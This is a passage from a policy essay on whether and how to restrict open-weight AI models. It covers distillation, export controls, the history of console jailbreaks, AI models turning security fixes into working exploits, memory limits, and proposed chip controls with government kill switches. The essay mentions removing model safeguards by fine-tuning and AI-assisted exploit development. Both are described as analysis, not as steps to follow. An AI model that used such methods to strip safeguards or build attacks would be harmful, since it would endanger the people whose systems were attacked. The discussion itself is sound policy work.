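If the accusation is true, distillation weakens the otherwise tight control that providers have over hosted models. The user never gets the weights, but enough of the model's answers can help someone build a similar model and publish it. Anthropic had earlier accused three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of under 700 exchanges per account, which a legitimate heavy user could easily reach. Stout argues that the provider is still best placed to detect distillation, because it can compare payments, network addresses and patterns of questions across accounts.

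The case for restricting open weights starts from the fact that nobody can take them back once they are released. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya accepts this part of the argument in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). A developer can't limit how many questions people ask a model on their own hardware, or repair its safeguards once someone has removed them. If open-weight models become better than human experts at breaking into computers, everyone who wants that ability will have it.

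However, the same firm points out that lawyers and security testers have legitimate uses for open weights. Lawyers have some documents that are too sensitive to send to another company's server, and hosted models refuse to help security testers attack a client's systems even when the client has given written permission. The break-in at Hugging Face supports the firm's argument, since a closed model carried out the attack and an open one helped with the defence. OpenAI took around ten days to notice the attack. But this is only one incident, and OpenAI could at least stop its models once it knew.

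Stout also objects that a ban would protect a few American companies from competition. He thinks local models may be the only affordable way to put phishing detection and similar defences on billions of devices. In *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, Schiffer (2026) argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI or in a range of other new technologies.

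In July, Anthropic called for measures short of a ban: tighter limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for smaller developers. Mishcon de Reya thought this was the right structure but said that a rich laboratory can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team, and that AI companies shouldn't set the thresholds alone.

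MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, wants compulsory tests that treat Chinese models like any others. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, rejects both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. Testing what a model can do makes more sense than a rule based on where it was made, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous wherever it comes from. But a test only keeps a model out of circulation if someone can stop a model that fails from being published.

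The Chinese government could restrict the release of Chinese open-weight models. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness and the encouragement of open source, which many took as a promise that the releases would continue. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted that Xi then spoke of keeping AI secure and controllable, and judged that the government hadn't yet decided how to balance the two. If it chose control, the supply of new open-weight models would shrink a great deal, whatever Washington did, but the existing ones would still be on people's disks.

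### What export controls can reach

An export control forbids sending something abroad, or giving it to a foreigner, without a licence. It works best on objects that somebody has to ship, such as chips. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Lawfare, September 2026), Khawam argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

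Governments could control a model while its weights are still on the developer's own servers, before publication. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. It exempted open-weight models, so it would have helped keep closed weights secret but would not have restricted published ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, according to Just Security. The Fable order went further in one respect, since it treated answering a foreigner's questions as an export even though the weights never left Anthropic's servers. A court might have disagreed with that interpretation, because the Commerce Department had previously told cloud companies that using software remotely was generally not an export.

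Requiring a licence to publish weights would effectively ban open release. A developer would have to identify every downloader, and Just Security argued in another article that this would defeat the purpose of open access while doing little about misuse at home. A licence requirement would also raise a constitutional question. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

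The measures Bessent threatened against Moonshot would mostly affect the company, not its model files. Stout explains that putting a firm on the Entity List, the government's main export blacklist, restricts what Americans may send to it. An American could still download Kimi K3 from a public site, and freely published software generally falls outside the export rules. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a sanctions law, allows broader bans but exempts "informational materials". Courts relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked parts of President Trump's restrictions on TikTok.

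Sanctions might still scare American companies into removing Moonshot's models from their repositories and servers, even if a court would have sided with the companies. That would matter most for the largest open-weight models, which few people can run at home. Many customers use these models through companies that rent out computing power, and a government can give those companies orders, as it did with Anthropic. But it would have to find and instruct each one, including those abroad, and a company that had already downloaded a model could keep running it on its own servers.

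## How reliable the lock has to be

A console maker can tolerate a lock that a few owners break. If 1 per cent of owners unlock their consoles and never pay for a game again, the maker loses at most about 1 per cent of its game sales, assuming those owners used to buy about as many games as others did. It loses less if some of them wouldn't have bought the games anyway. Hawking (2026), in *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation*, expects serious trouble for Sony only if unlocking spreads from hobbyists to ordinary owners. Nvidia's mining limiter didn't have to be perfect either, since it only had to deter most miners.

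A safety rule may need a much better lock, because a few people who get past it may be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose 100 people want to use a forbidden model for a terrible attack, and each has a 1 per cent chance of having an unlocked device. The chance that a particular one of them has no such device is 0.99, so the chance that none of them has one is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The chance that at least one has an unlocked device is therefore:

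1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

The lock that costs the console maker 1 per cent of its sales has a 63 per cent chance of letting at least one attacker through. To reduce that risk to 1 per cent, each attacker's chance of success would have to be about 1 in 10,000.

The calculation treats the 100 chances as independent, but real failures come in groups, because a method that unlocks one device usually works on every device of the same model with the same software. In the extreme case, a lock might have a 1 per cent chance of failing for everybody and otherwise hold for everybody. The chance that at least one attacker gets through would then be only 1 per cent.

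Attackers would also search deliberately for a way past the lock, which makes the figure worse and probably matters more. The 1 per cent describes owners in general, most of whom never try to unlock anything. An attacker would look for a published method, buy an unlocked machine second-hand or pay someone to help. If searching raised each attacker's chance of success to 10 per cent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 99.997 per cent.

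### When a leaky lock still helps

Many harms grow with the number of people who cause them. If 10,000 people would use a certain model to write fraudulent messages and a lock stops 9,000 of them, this fraud falls by about 90%, assuming the people it stops would have sent as many messages as the rest. The same goes for spam, harassment and faked intimate pictures. A lock against these harms needs to be about as reliable as a console maker needs its own lock to be.

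An imperfect lock can help against disasters too. The 63 per cent is only the chance that somebody has the model, and their attack may still fail. If each attacker who has the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 attackers succeeds is about 9.5 per cent with no lock and about 0.1 per cent with a lock that 1 per cent of them get past.

This reply is weaker if the people who get past the lock are also the most dangerous. A criminal group that can break a phone's security, or afford to hire someone who can, is probably also better at using the AI model it unlocks. A lock that stops 99 per cent of attackers would then prevent much less than 99 per cent of the harm.

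### How long locks have lasted

The table gives the time between a device's release and the first major public break that let owners get round the maker's control.

| Device | Release | First major public break | Time held | Could an update repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | June 2007 | July 2007 | Weeks | Yes |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | Early 2018 | About a year | Not the worst flaw |
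| Nintendo Switch 2 | June 2025 | October 2026 | 16 months | Yes |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | October 2022 | About two years | Yes |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | 2010 | Over three years | Only partly |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | Over 12 years | No |

The Switch 2 went through the usual cycle of jailbreak and repair. Its first public jailbreak relied on SmileBASIC 4, an approved interpreter sold in Nintendo's own shop that lets owners write and run small programs. An earlier version had helped people break the lock on the older 3DS. Doolan (2026), in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*, reported that SmileBASIC 4 soon disappeared from the shop. An update on 10 November, 19 days after the jailbreak came out, apparently closed the flaw that had let owners reach the rest of the system from the program.

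Sony's cycle of jailbreaks and fixes has sped up. For years, PS5 jailbreaks worked only on old versions of the console's software, but one released around the end of September 2026 worked on a version from July. According to TechSpot's *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreaking is here, with homebrew, modding, and reverse engineering* (2026), Sony fixed the flaw it used, a developer demonstrated what looked like a jailbreak of the fixed version, and Sony released another update. The developer kept the second method private. Other people may have broken locks without announcing it, so each lock may have failed earlier than the date in the table.

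An update fixes a console's lock only if the owner installs it. Parreno (2026), in *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon*, advised owners who wanted the September jailbreak to take their consoles offline and avoid updates. Console makers discourage skipping updates by requiring current software for online play and many new games. An authority controlling AI models would have less leverage, because a downloaded model works offline and someone who already has the model they want doesn't need updates.

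Makers can't repair flaws in a chip's permanent start-up code on devices they have already sold. The original Switch had such a flaw, and Nintendo could remove it only from newly made consoles. In 2019 a researcher published another that affected every iPhone model from the 4S (2011) to the X (2017). It was more useful to an owner than to a thief or a spy, because using it required a cable and its effects didn't survive a restart.

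The PlayStation 3's signature scheme was mathematically sound, but it needed a new random number for every signature, and Sony had used the same one repeatedly. Hobbyists could therefore calculate a private key from the published signatures and sign their own programs.

The Xbox One's lock held longest. People had found smaller holes, but TechSpot calls the attack that researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented in March 2026 the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. Gaasedelen briefly disturbed the chip's power supply as it started up, which required new tools for seeing what the chip was doing. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) called this an impressive feat. Microsoft can't fix the flaw with an update, but TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* reports that the attack works only on the original model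 and is too complex for widespread use.

A well-designed lock can hold for more than a decade against owners who have physical access to the machine, which is longer than Doctorow's argument would suggest. But the Xbox One may have had fewer determined attackers than other consoles, because owners could run their own programs in Microsoft's developer mode and play many of the same games on a PC.

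The PlayStation 3's history suggests that a lock's reliability depends partly on how many people have a reason to break it. Sony at first let owners install Linux, which gave hobbyists a legitimate way to experiment. In early 2010 a hacker used that feature to reach restricted parts of the machine. Sony then withdrew it, and within a year hobbyists had broken the console's security much more thoroughly. Many people, including researchers and small businesses with harmless aims, would have a reason to break a lock on AI models, and a criminal could use any method they published.

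### AI tools for attack and repair

In most of these cases, a small number of skilled people spent months or years on the work. AI tools now do part of it. Hajhamid, the researcher who broke the Switch 2, had OpenAI's coding tool Codex do most of the work in about two weeks. Codex could send input to the console and see its video output. According to TechSpot, a device made for flicking light switches pressed the power button whenever Codex crashed the console. Hawking suspects that AI also explains the faster PS5 breaks but has no direct evidence.

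Stronger evidence comes from ordinary software. A security fix shows an attacker where the flaw was, because the attacker can compare the program before and after. Turning that clue into a working attack used to take specialists weeks, which gave users time to install the fix. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested how well Anthropic's models could do it. ("N-day" flaws are ones that the maker has disclosed but that remain on devices without the fix.)

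The researchers gave the models 21 fixes for the Windows kernel, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish. Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, produced eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The eight cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. The model would have finished all of them before Microsoft's automatic update service, on its typical schedule, delivered the fixes to any machine. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be attacked, but the model triggered 13 of those 14.

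Each attack in the Windows test started from a program already running on the machine with few privileges. A remote criminal would first have to get that far, but an owner who wants to unlock a device starts there, so the test is more like jailbreaking than a remote break-in. It was easier than breaking a well-locked console in other ways, because the researchers could give the model detailed information about the programs and run its code freely.

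Open-weight models can now do similar work. In a test reported on 29 October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users would have received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. The report is listed in *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

Z.ai knew in advance that the model was good at hacking. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company announced in August that it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners got access during the delay. Many organisations take much longer than two weeks to install a fix.

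A lock meant to keep out AI models that are good at breaking software would have to withstand attacks by people using those same models on other computers. Console makers never had this problem, because a console doesn't have to withstand attacks by the games it blocks.

AI has also made repair much faster. In early 2026 Anthropic and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them highly serious, almost a fifth of the number of such flaws it fixed in all of 2025. The pace rose again with Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla attributes the increase to better models and better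 ways of separating real flaws from false reports.

A device maker has an advantage over an attacker because it has the source code and can search for flaws before it sells anything. A thorough AI search would be especially valuable for the permanent start-up code. Xiao and colleagues also recommend rewriting important parts in programming languages that prevent common memory errors, and adding hardware protections that block whole classes of attack. Future locks may therefore be harder to break than today's, at least through software.

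But Firefox is a favourable case for the defender, because its users want the fixes and the browser downloads them automatically. Someone unlocking their own computer wants the flaw to remain, and may keep an old machine because it has one. To benefit fully from faster repair, an authority would have to force owners to update, as CNAS proposed for data-centre chips. Forced updates still wouldn't fix devices whose makers no longer support them, or flaws in code that can't be changed.

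### Computers that are already unlocked

Every unit of a new console has the maker's lock on the day it goes on sale, whereas a lock on AI models would be introduced when most computers in use are unlocked. Well over a billion PCs run Windows, and nearly all of them will run any inference program their owners install. Many can run only small models, but in the example of the 100 attackers, each attacker's chance of having an unlocked computer is already close to 100 per cent.

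A rule that covered only new machines would leave many unlocked ones in use for years. Suppose that from 2027 every new PC had to check models, and that owners retired 15 per cent of the remaining older machines each year. After five years, 44 per cent of the older machines would still be in use. After ten years, about 20 per cent would be, or about 200 million if there were a billion to begin with. People who wanted an unlocked computer could keep theirs or buy a used one, so the people the rule was meant to stop would find these machines most easily.

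Makers can add some locks to machines they have already sold. Google is doing so on Android phones through its own update system. Microsoft and Apple could try the same on PCs, but many PC owners could install Linux instead, or refuse the update and disconnect the machine.

The other difference is that one leaked copy of a model's weights can serve everyone, while unlocking a console unlocks only that console. Suppose a developer sent an encrypted model to a million locked devices, and each owner had a one-in-a-million chance of extracting the weights. The chance that at least one would succeed is again about 63 per cent. That person could publish the file, and anyone with an unlocked computer and enough memory could run it.

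Games come close to this through emulators, programs that imitate a console on a PC. Major games for the original Switch often appeared on emulators almost as soon as they reached shops, according to TechSpot. But writing an emulator for a new console can take years, whereas programs that run AI models on PCs are already free and common.

An open-weight release has the same effect as a leak, but the developer intends it. A lock on new devices can't reverse either, though it could reduce the number of people who run the model.

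### How much memory a model needs

Memory limits what people can do with an unlocked computer, and no bug will get round it. A model's parameters are, near enough, its weights, and the space they take up is:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 30 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs 15 gigabytes of memory. At the same precision, a model with a trillion parameters needs 500 gigabytes. Real files are a little larger, partly because they keep some weights at higher precision. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, gives 15 gigabytes for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and 17 for a Gemma model with 31 billion. The computer also needs memory for the conversation, and long conversations need more.

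Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold either of those models. The trillion-parameter model would need 16 such cards, or four laptops with 128 gigabytes each and almost nothing to spare. The owner could instead read the weights from a disk. At 10 gigabytes a second, a model of that size that used all its weights for every token would take 50 seconds per token, or nearly two hours for a 100-word answer. Models that use only a few experts at a time would be faster, but still slow. Renting a server is easier, but a government can give orders to the company that provides it.

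A locked console has enough memory to run a useful AI model once someone breaks the lock. *Jailbroken PS5s Can Run Their Own AI Models Now* (Parreno, 2026) describes an app that runs models on the PS5's graphics processor, and quotes a social media post reporting that a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters produced 20 tokens a second. That speed is plausible, since the weights take up about 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits and the console can read about 448 gigabytes a second, which allows at most about 33 tokens a second. However, the model would fill most of the console's 16 gigabytes of memory, so its weights may have been rounded to fewer than 4 bits. The same post mentions rising memory prices and a shortage of RTX 5090s, which may slow the spread of home AI more than Sony's lock does.

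The memory limit restricts a model's size but doesn't set a fixed limit on its ability. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the most memory Apple offered in a MacBook Pro stayed at 128 gigabytes from May 2024 to May 2026, while the top score among open-weight models that could run on one rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined test. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 47 and fills most of the laptop's memory, while the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 46 and takes up less than a fifth as much space. These scores are for the uncompressed models, and the article estimates that rounding their weights to 4 bits usually lowers the score by one to three points.

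### How far home models lag

In the latest published estimate for home hardware, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on a single top gaming card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag in real work may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular tests.

Newer estimates include open-weight models too big for a home computer. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In October it estimated the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The gap is probably larger than either figure for models that fit on a gaming graphics card, because those models have to be small as well as open.

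Osman (2026) predicted in *The Desktop Frontier* that a model running on a single RTX 5090 gaming card would match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. If both are right, that level of ability will reach a gaming card around the end of 2027, about two years after it first appeared. Osman founded a company that promotes local AI, so the forecast is more likely to be too early than too late.

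A lag of one or two years gives defenders some time. The UK's AI Security Institute describes the gap between closed and open models as a window in which people with access to the best closed systems can prepare for what open ones will soon do. Mozilla used the window this way in April 2026, making extensive repairs to Firefox four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Firefox still wasn't safe, because GLM-5.3 could build attacks from later fixes.

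Most of the console locks in the table held for one to four years. A lock on AI models that held as long could lengthen the window for anyone who had only locked devices. On the PCs people already own, the window's length depends on how quickly developers fit the same ability into less memory and how much a larger machine costs.

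## Who holds the keys, and what the law says

Many console makers sell the machine at a loss, which they recover from fees on games, as Zittrain explained in *Strategies for a Generative Future* (2008). Suppose a console costs 450 dollars to make and sells for 400, and the maker earns 10 dollars on each game. The maker loses money on anyone who buys fewer than five games, and an owner who can run unapproved copies may never buy five. Apple has a similar reason to lock the iPhone, because it takes a share of much of what people buy in apps.

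Nvidia has the opposite interest, since every additional model that people want to run creates demand for its chips. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that how a company makes money can help predict its position. That fits Nvidia, as well as Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and didn't sign. It fits Google and OpenAI less well, because they signed even though they also sell mostly closed models. A more cynical commentary in Fortune, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), identifies a business interest behind every company's opposition to a ban.

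A chipmaker can still profit from a lock if it sells a separate product for the use it blocks, as Nvidia tried to do with cryptocurrency mining. A chipmaker could sell a cheap gaming card that runs AI models slowly and an expensive card that runs them fast, but it would have no reason to care which model the customer ran. Google has a stronger motive. It controls Android and sells its own hosted models, so it could gain by keeping rival models off phones, though it would risk a fight with competition regulators.

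A lock that keeps dangerous models off most computers would therefore probably need government backing, but governments have mixed motives too. According to SiliconANGLE, the US Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its export blacklist while officials were accusing them of copying American models. Officials with a list of approved models could use it to protect American companies and describe every refusal as a safety decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

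### Competition, privacy and research

Compulsory approval would burden small developers most, as Mishcon de Reya warned. If testing a model cost a million dollars, a laboratory that had spent 100 million dollars on training would pay another 1 per cent for testing, while a hospital that had spent 10,000 dollars on fine-tuning would pay 100 times that amount. The industry letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that open weights create competition among cloud services and applications as well as among model developers, and keep customers from depending on a single provider. The signatories stand to gain from this argument, but it is sound, and an expensive approval process would undo some of those benefits.

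How a lock affects privacy depends on its design. A computer can check a model's signature without revealing which model its owner is loading. The owner loses privacy if the authority also requires reports that the lock is working, or tries to control what people ask. A lock could also reduce privacy indirectly by pushing people towards hosted models, whose providers can keep records.

Those records can be very sensitive. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities, and the company's leaders decided against it. If the attacker had used a model running on their own computer, OpenAI would have had no record of the posts. People will disagree about whether that is a reason to restrict such models or to protect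 them.

Independent researchers would need permission to run many of the models they study. For example, a researcher may have to remove a model's safeguards to find out how much they achieve, which produces the kind of file an authority would refuse to sign. The authority could license researchers, but it would then be choosing who can check its decisions.

### Uranium, medicines and AI chips

Supporters of strict controls on AI chips often compare those controls to the ones on uranium. The specialist who looked for a way to block only dangerous computations, and found none, thinks this comparison fails. In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can watch the enrichment plants and reactors without watching the people who use the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, so a government that wants to control what they do has to look at what their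 users are doing.

The specialist accepts some export controls and checks on chip buyers, but fears that anything much stricter would intrude on everyone. Whoever ran the controls would have great power over a resource the whole economy needed. In a country whose democracy was already weakening, leaders could use that power to stay in office permanently. The specialist thinks that this outcome could be worse than no future at all, and that the risk of it may be larger than the one the controls were meant to reduce.

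Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers objections of this kind to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. Under the plan, chip factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips would register with the government and accept inspections. Customers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and would have to be able to prove what code they were running.

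Alexander compares this with American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, and pharmacies must enter each sale in a database that doctors can consult. A month's supply of Xanax still costs only about 14 dollars. Alexander concedes that the rules cause a lot of aggravation and occasional severe shortages, but doesn't think they have made the country a surveillance state. He expects chip regulation to go from about average strictness among American industries to stricter than about 95 per cent of them. He adds that hardly anyone noticed when the Trump administration adopted several similar controls in January 2026, including identity checks on chipmakers' customers.

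The Xanax comparison shows that a government can inspect factories without oppressing the public. It doesn't fully answer the point about uranium, because Xanax, like uranium, isn't general-purpose. A record of someone's prescriptions is private, but it reveals far less than a record of everything they have asked an AI model.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of the plan, focuses on this difference. According to the review, Plan A would let governments monitor data centres by tapping their optical cables, with access to readable text. In the plan's forecast, nearly the whole economy runs on AI, so the taps could reveal nearly everything.

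Plan A calls for "zero data retention" in consumer services, which means the provider doesn't store conversations. The reviewer thinks this promise is weak. By the review's account, the plan allows computing equivalent to up to 100,000 H100 chips with a full guarantee of zero retention, 100 million with a partial guarantee, and 100 billion with none. If the world used all of these allowances, the full guarantee would cover about a millionth of the total. The plan also has elaborate measures to keep either country from abandoning the deal, but nothing comparable to make them respect privacy.

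One defender of the plan replied that the US government can already, in theory, read conversations with hosted models, so people would lose only the option of running new open-weight models themselves, which few use. The reviewer answered that companies also run open-weight models on their own servers to keep data private. People who don't use a private option still benefit when others do, as with encryption, because officials can't treat its use as a sign of guilt. Another participant noted that officials currently have to demand records from a company and give a reason. This difference seems the most important, because a company can challenge a demand in court but may not know when officials are using a tap.

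### Who could switch the chips off

Under Plan A, the chips in data centres would eventually contain cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt their work. Both governments would hold keys to both countries' AI. The reviewer objects that the plan has no procedure for settling a dispute before one government uses its keys. In one episode of the scenario, the two presidents bargain, trade threats and yell at each other until they agree to ban a training method.

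Alexander argues that power would become more concentrated without a deal, because one company or one government would probably win the race to build the most capable AI. Plan A predicts that under its proposal, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading laboratory's computing power by 2035.

A more pessimistic participant in the discussion of the review argued that for every plan that restrains the governments carrying it out, there is a similar plan without the restraints, which those governments would prefer. One of Plan A's authors replied that power shared among several governments is still much less dangerous than a single dictator. The objection applies to any plan that relies on governments, so it doesn't help much in choosing between such plans. But it is a good reason to prefer controls that would do little damage in the wrong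 hands, and by that standard a register of chip factories is much safer than a tap on every data centre.

### Plan A's ban on new open-weight models

From 2030, Plan A would have the United States and China stop large companies from training new open-weight models. Alexander stresses that nobody would search personal computers, because the ban would work by cutting off the supply of new models.

He still calls the ban "a genuine cost to freedom". In its defence, he says that open-weight models can't have the safeguards that the government demanded for Claude Fable, and that they might disappear for commercial reasons anyway. Recent open-weight models cost more than 100 million dollars to train. If a leading model costs 10 billion dollars in 2030, few companies may want to give one away.

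Plan A tries to replace open weights with open research. Companies could keep their weights private but would have to publish their methods, so that any company with as much computing power could build something comparable. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government could ban open weights without requiring companies to publish their methods. It could also order foreign companies to block its citizens from using their models, and he expects the companies to obey an order from Washington. People could get around the block with a virtual private network, but many wouldn't know how.

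The ban may not be essential to Plan A. The author who replied to the review wrote that the plan would still work without it, and with much more computing under zero data retention. When another reader warned that terrorists would then use open-weight models to engineer pandemics, the author agreed that they probably would eventually, but hoped that better defences would by then prevent the worst outcomes. Those defences don't exist yet, so dropping the ban would mean accepting a large risk.

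Alexander is right that a ban on training doesn't require anyone to inspect home computers, as long as training a dangerous model takes a data centre.

### A limit of eight chips

The writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a stricter limit. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity. A page on the book's website, *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, proposes making it illegal for a person to own more than about eight H100 chips without monitoring. They also want a ban on research into more powerful AI.

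They admit that something would be lost, but nine H100s would cost at least 270,000 dollars, so the limit would affect few people. They think a limit that is too low does far less harm than one that is too high, because the first would keep some people from pursuing interesting projects and the second would result in everyone's death.

The limit makes sense only as a control on training and research. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second, so eight of them would need about 400 years for a training run of 10^26 operations, even at full speed. But together they have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each. Someone who stayed within the limit could therefore run almost any open-weight model now available without being monitored.

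Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that more efficient algorithms could let people build dangerous AI with less computing power, so the limit might have to fall. Eight H100s are roughly as fast as 48 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards. If the limit fell by a factor of 50, it would cover a single gaming PC, and millions of PC owners would need monitoring or permission.

### Laws that protect locks

In the United States, breaking a lock on a device can be illegal even if the owner copies nothing. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including the software in a phone.

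The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Copyright Office. The first round produced two. In 2024 the Office recommended more than two dozen, according to its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). The current exemptions, which the Office lists in *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, include one for jailbreaking smartphones to add or remove apps. The exemptions cover only breaking a lock, and selling a tool to do so generally remains illegal.

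The next round is under way. On 28 October 2026, the Office announced that it intends to recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions until October 2030 (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Opponents contested the remaining exemption, which covers repairing medical devices, so it will go through the full procedure alongside the proposals for new exemptions. The first comments were due on 7 December.

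The DMCA would probably protect a lock on AI models if the lock were part of a computer's operating system. The jailbreaking exemption might let some phone owners break the lock legally, but it doesn't cover ordinary PCs, whose owners haven't needed an exemption. Congress could also add a separate penalty for breaking the lock to any law requiring it.

Researchers could have more trouble. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the Copyright Office rejected an exemption that year for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. The Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from AI companies' control over their own services, including the ability to close a researcher's account, and not from the DMCA. That reasoning would fail if researchers had to break a lock on their own computers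 to run a model.

### Laws that require locks

The law already requires locks on some radio equipment. Software sets a modern radio's frequency and power, so the wrong software can disrupt other people's signals. In 2014 the US Federal Communications Commission adopted rules requiring makers of certain Wi-Fi equipment to stop owners from changing these settings. The rules covered only the radio, but the manufacturer TP-Link responded by blocking all outside software from its routers. In a 2016 settlement over a related violation, TP-Link agreed to work on letting owners install open-source software again.

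The European Union has a similar power. A 2014 directive lets the European Commission require radio equipment to accept only software that has passed a compliance check. The Commission must first choose which products the requirement applies to, and by 2025 it hadn't chosen any.

Anyone drafting a rule on AI models risks a reaction like TP-Link's. A PC maker required to block a few models might find it cheaper to block every inference program it hadn't approved.

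New laws on 3D printers come closer to a lock on AI models, because they require a machine to examine a file before using it. New York's law, which the governor signed in May 2026, requires "blocking technology" that stops a printer from making anything until an algorithm has checked that the file won't produce a gun or illegal gun parts. Fortune (2026) reported that the algorithm would compare each design with a digital library of gun parts and reject any that were similar. The requirement won't begin before 2029, and the state will postpone it further if a panel of experts finds the technology isn't ready.

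California followed in September with a law, AB 2047. Its main requirement can't take effect until the standards organisation ASTM acts, and printers people already own are exempt, according to *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026). Once ASTM acts, the state's justice department has two years to adopt performance standards, and manufacturers get more time to comply, as the gun-control group Moms Demand Action explains in *Leading the Way*. The law also makes it a crime to knowingly disable the blocking technology with a particular intent, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026).

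People who know the printers doubt that the technology can work. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, gives the example of a hand drill, which looks somewhat like a gun. If the algorithm accepts drills, gun designers can make their parts look like drills. Fabbaloo's *New York's New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* gives the example of an elephant with a gun part attached to its side. The printer's owner could print it whole and then cut off the gun part.

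A blocklist that checked AI models for close matches would have both of these problems, so the printer laws are a useful trial. Gun parts at least have to fit together and fire a bullet. If the experts can't produce a reliable detector for them, a reliable detector for dangerous models seems even less likely.

The laws may also face a free-speech challenge. Syracuse Law Review's article on "blueprint blocking" discusses whether the code for a gun part is more like protected speech or more like a component of the gun. Vagle found the law similarly unclear about model weights. Even if the laws survive, a similar exemption for existing machines would seriously weaken a rule on AI, because so many unlocked PCs can already run models.

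### Laws that open locks

By contrast, the EU's Digital Markets Act has since March 2024 required Apple and Google to let people install apps and app stores from other companies. The Act applies to the largest technology platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, and the European Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. The Commission hasn't applied the Act to games consoles. Japan has since introduced a similar law.

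A gatekeeper may still take measures to keep outside apps from endangering the device or its operating system, but only if those measures are strictly necessary and proportionate. If Apple chose on its own to let iPhones load only approved AI models, it might find this hard to justify. A model that helps its user attack someone else's computer doesn't necessarily endanger the phone it runs on. Apple would also have to explain why it wasn't just protecting its own AI services from competition.

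The Act restrains only companies, so the EU could pass another law requiring the lock. The two laws would then need careful drafting, because a rule forcing Apple to refuse certain models would also give the company an excuse to refuse others.

### Laws that protect private computing

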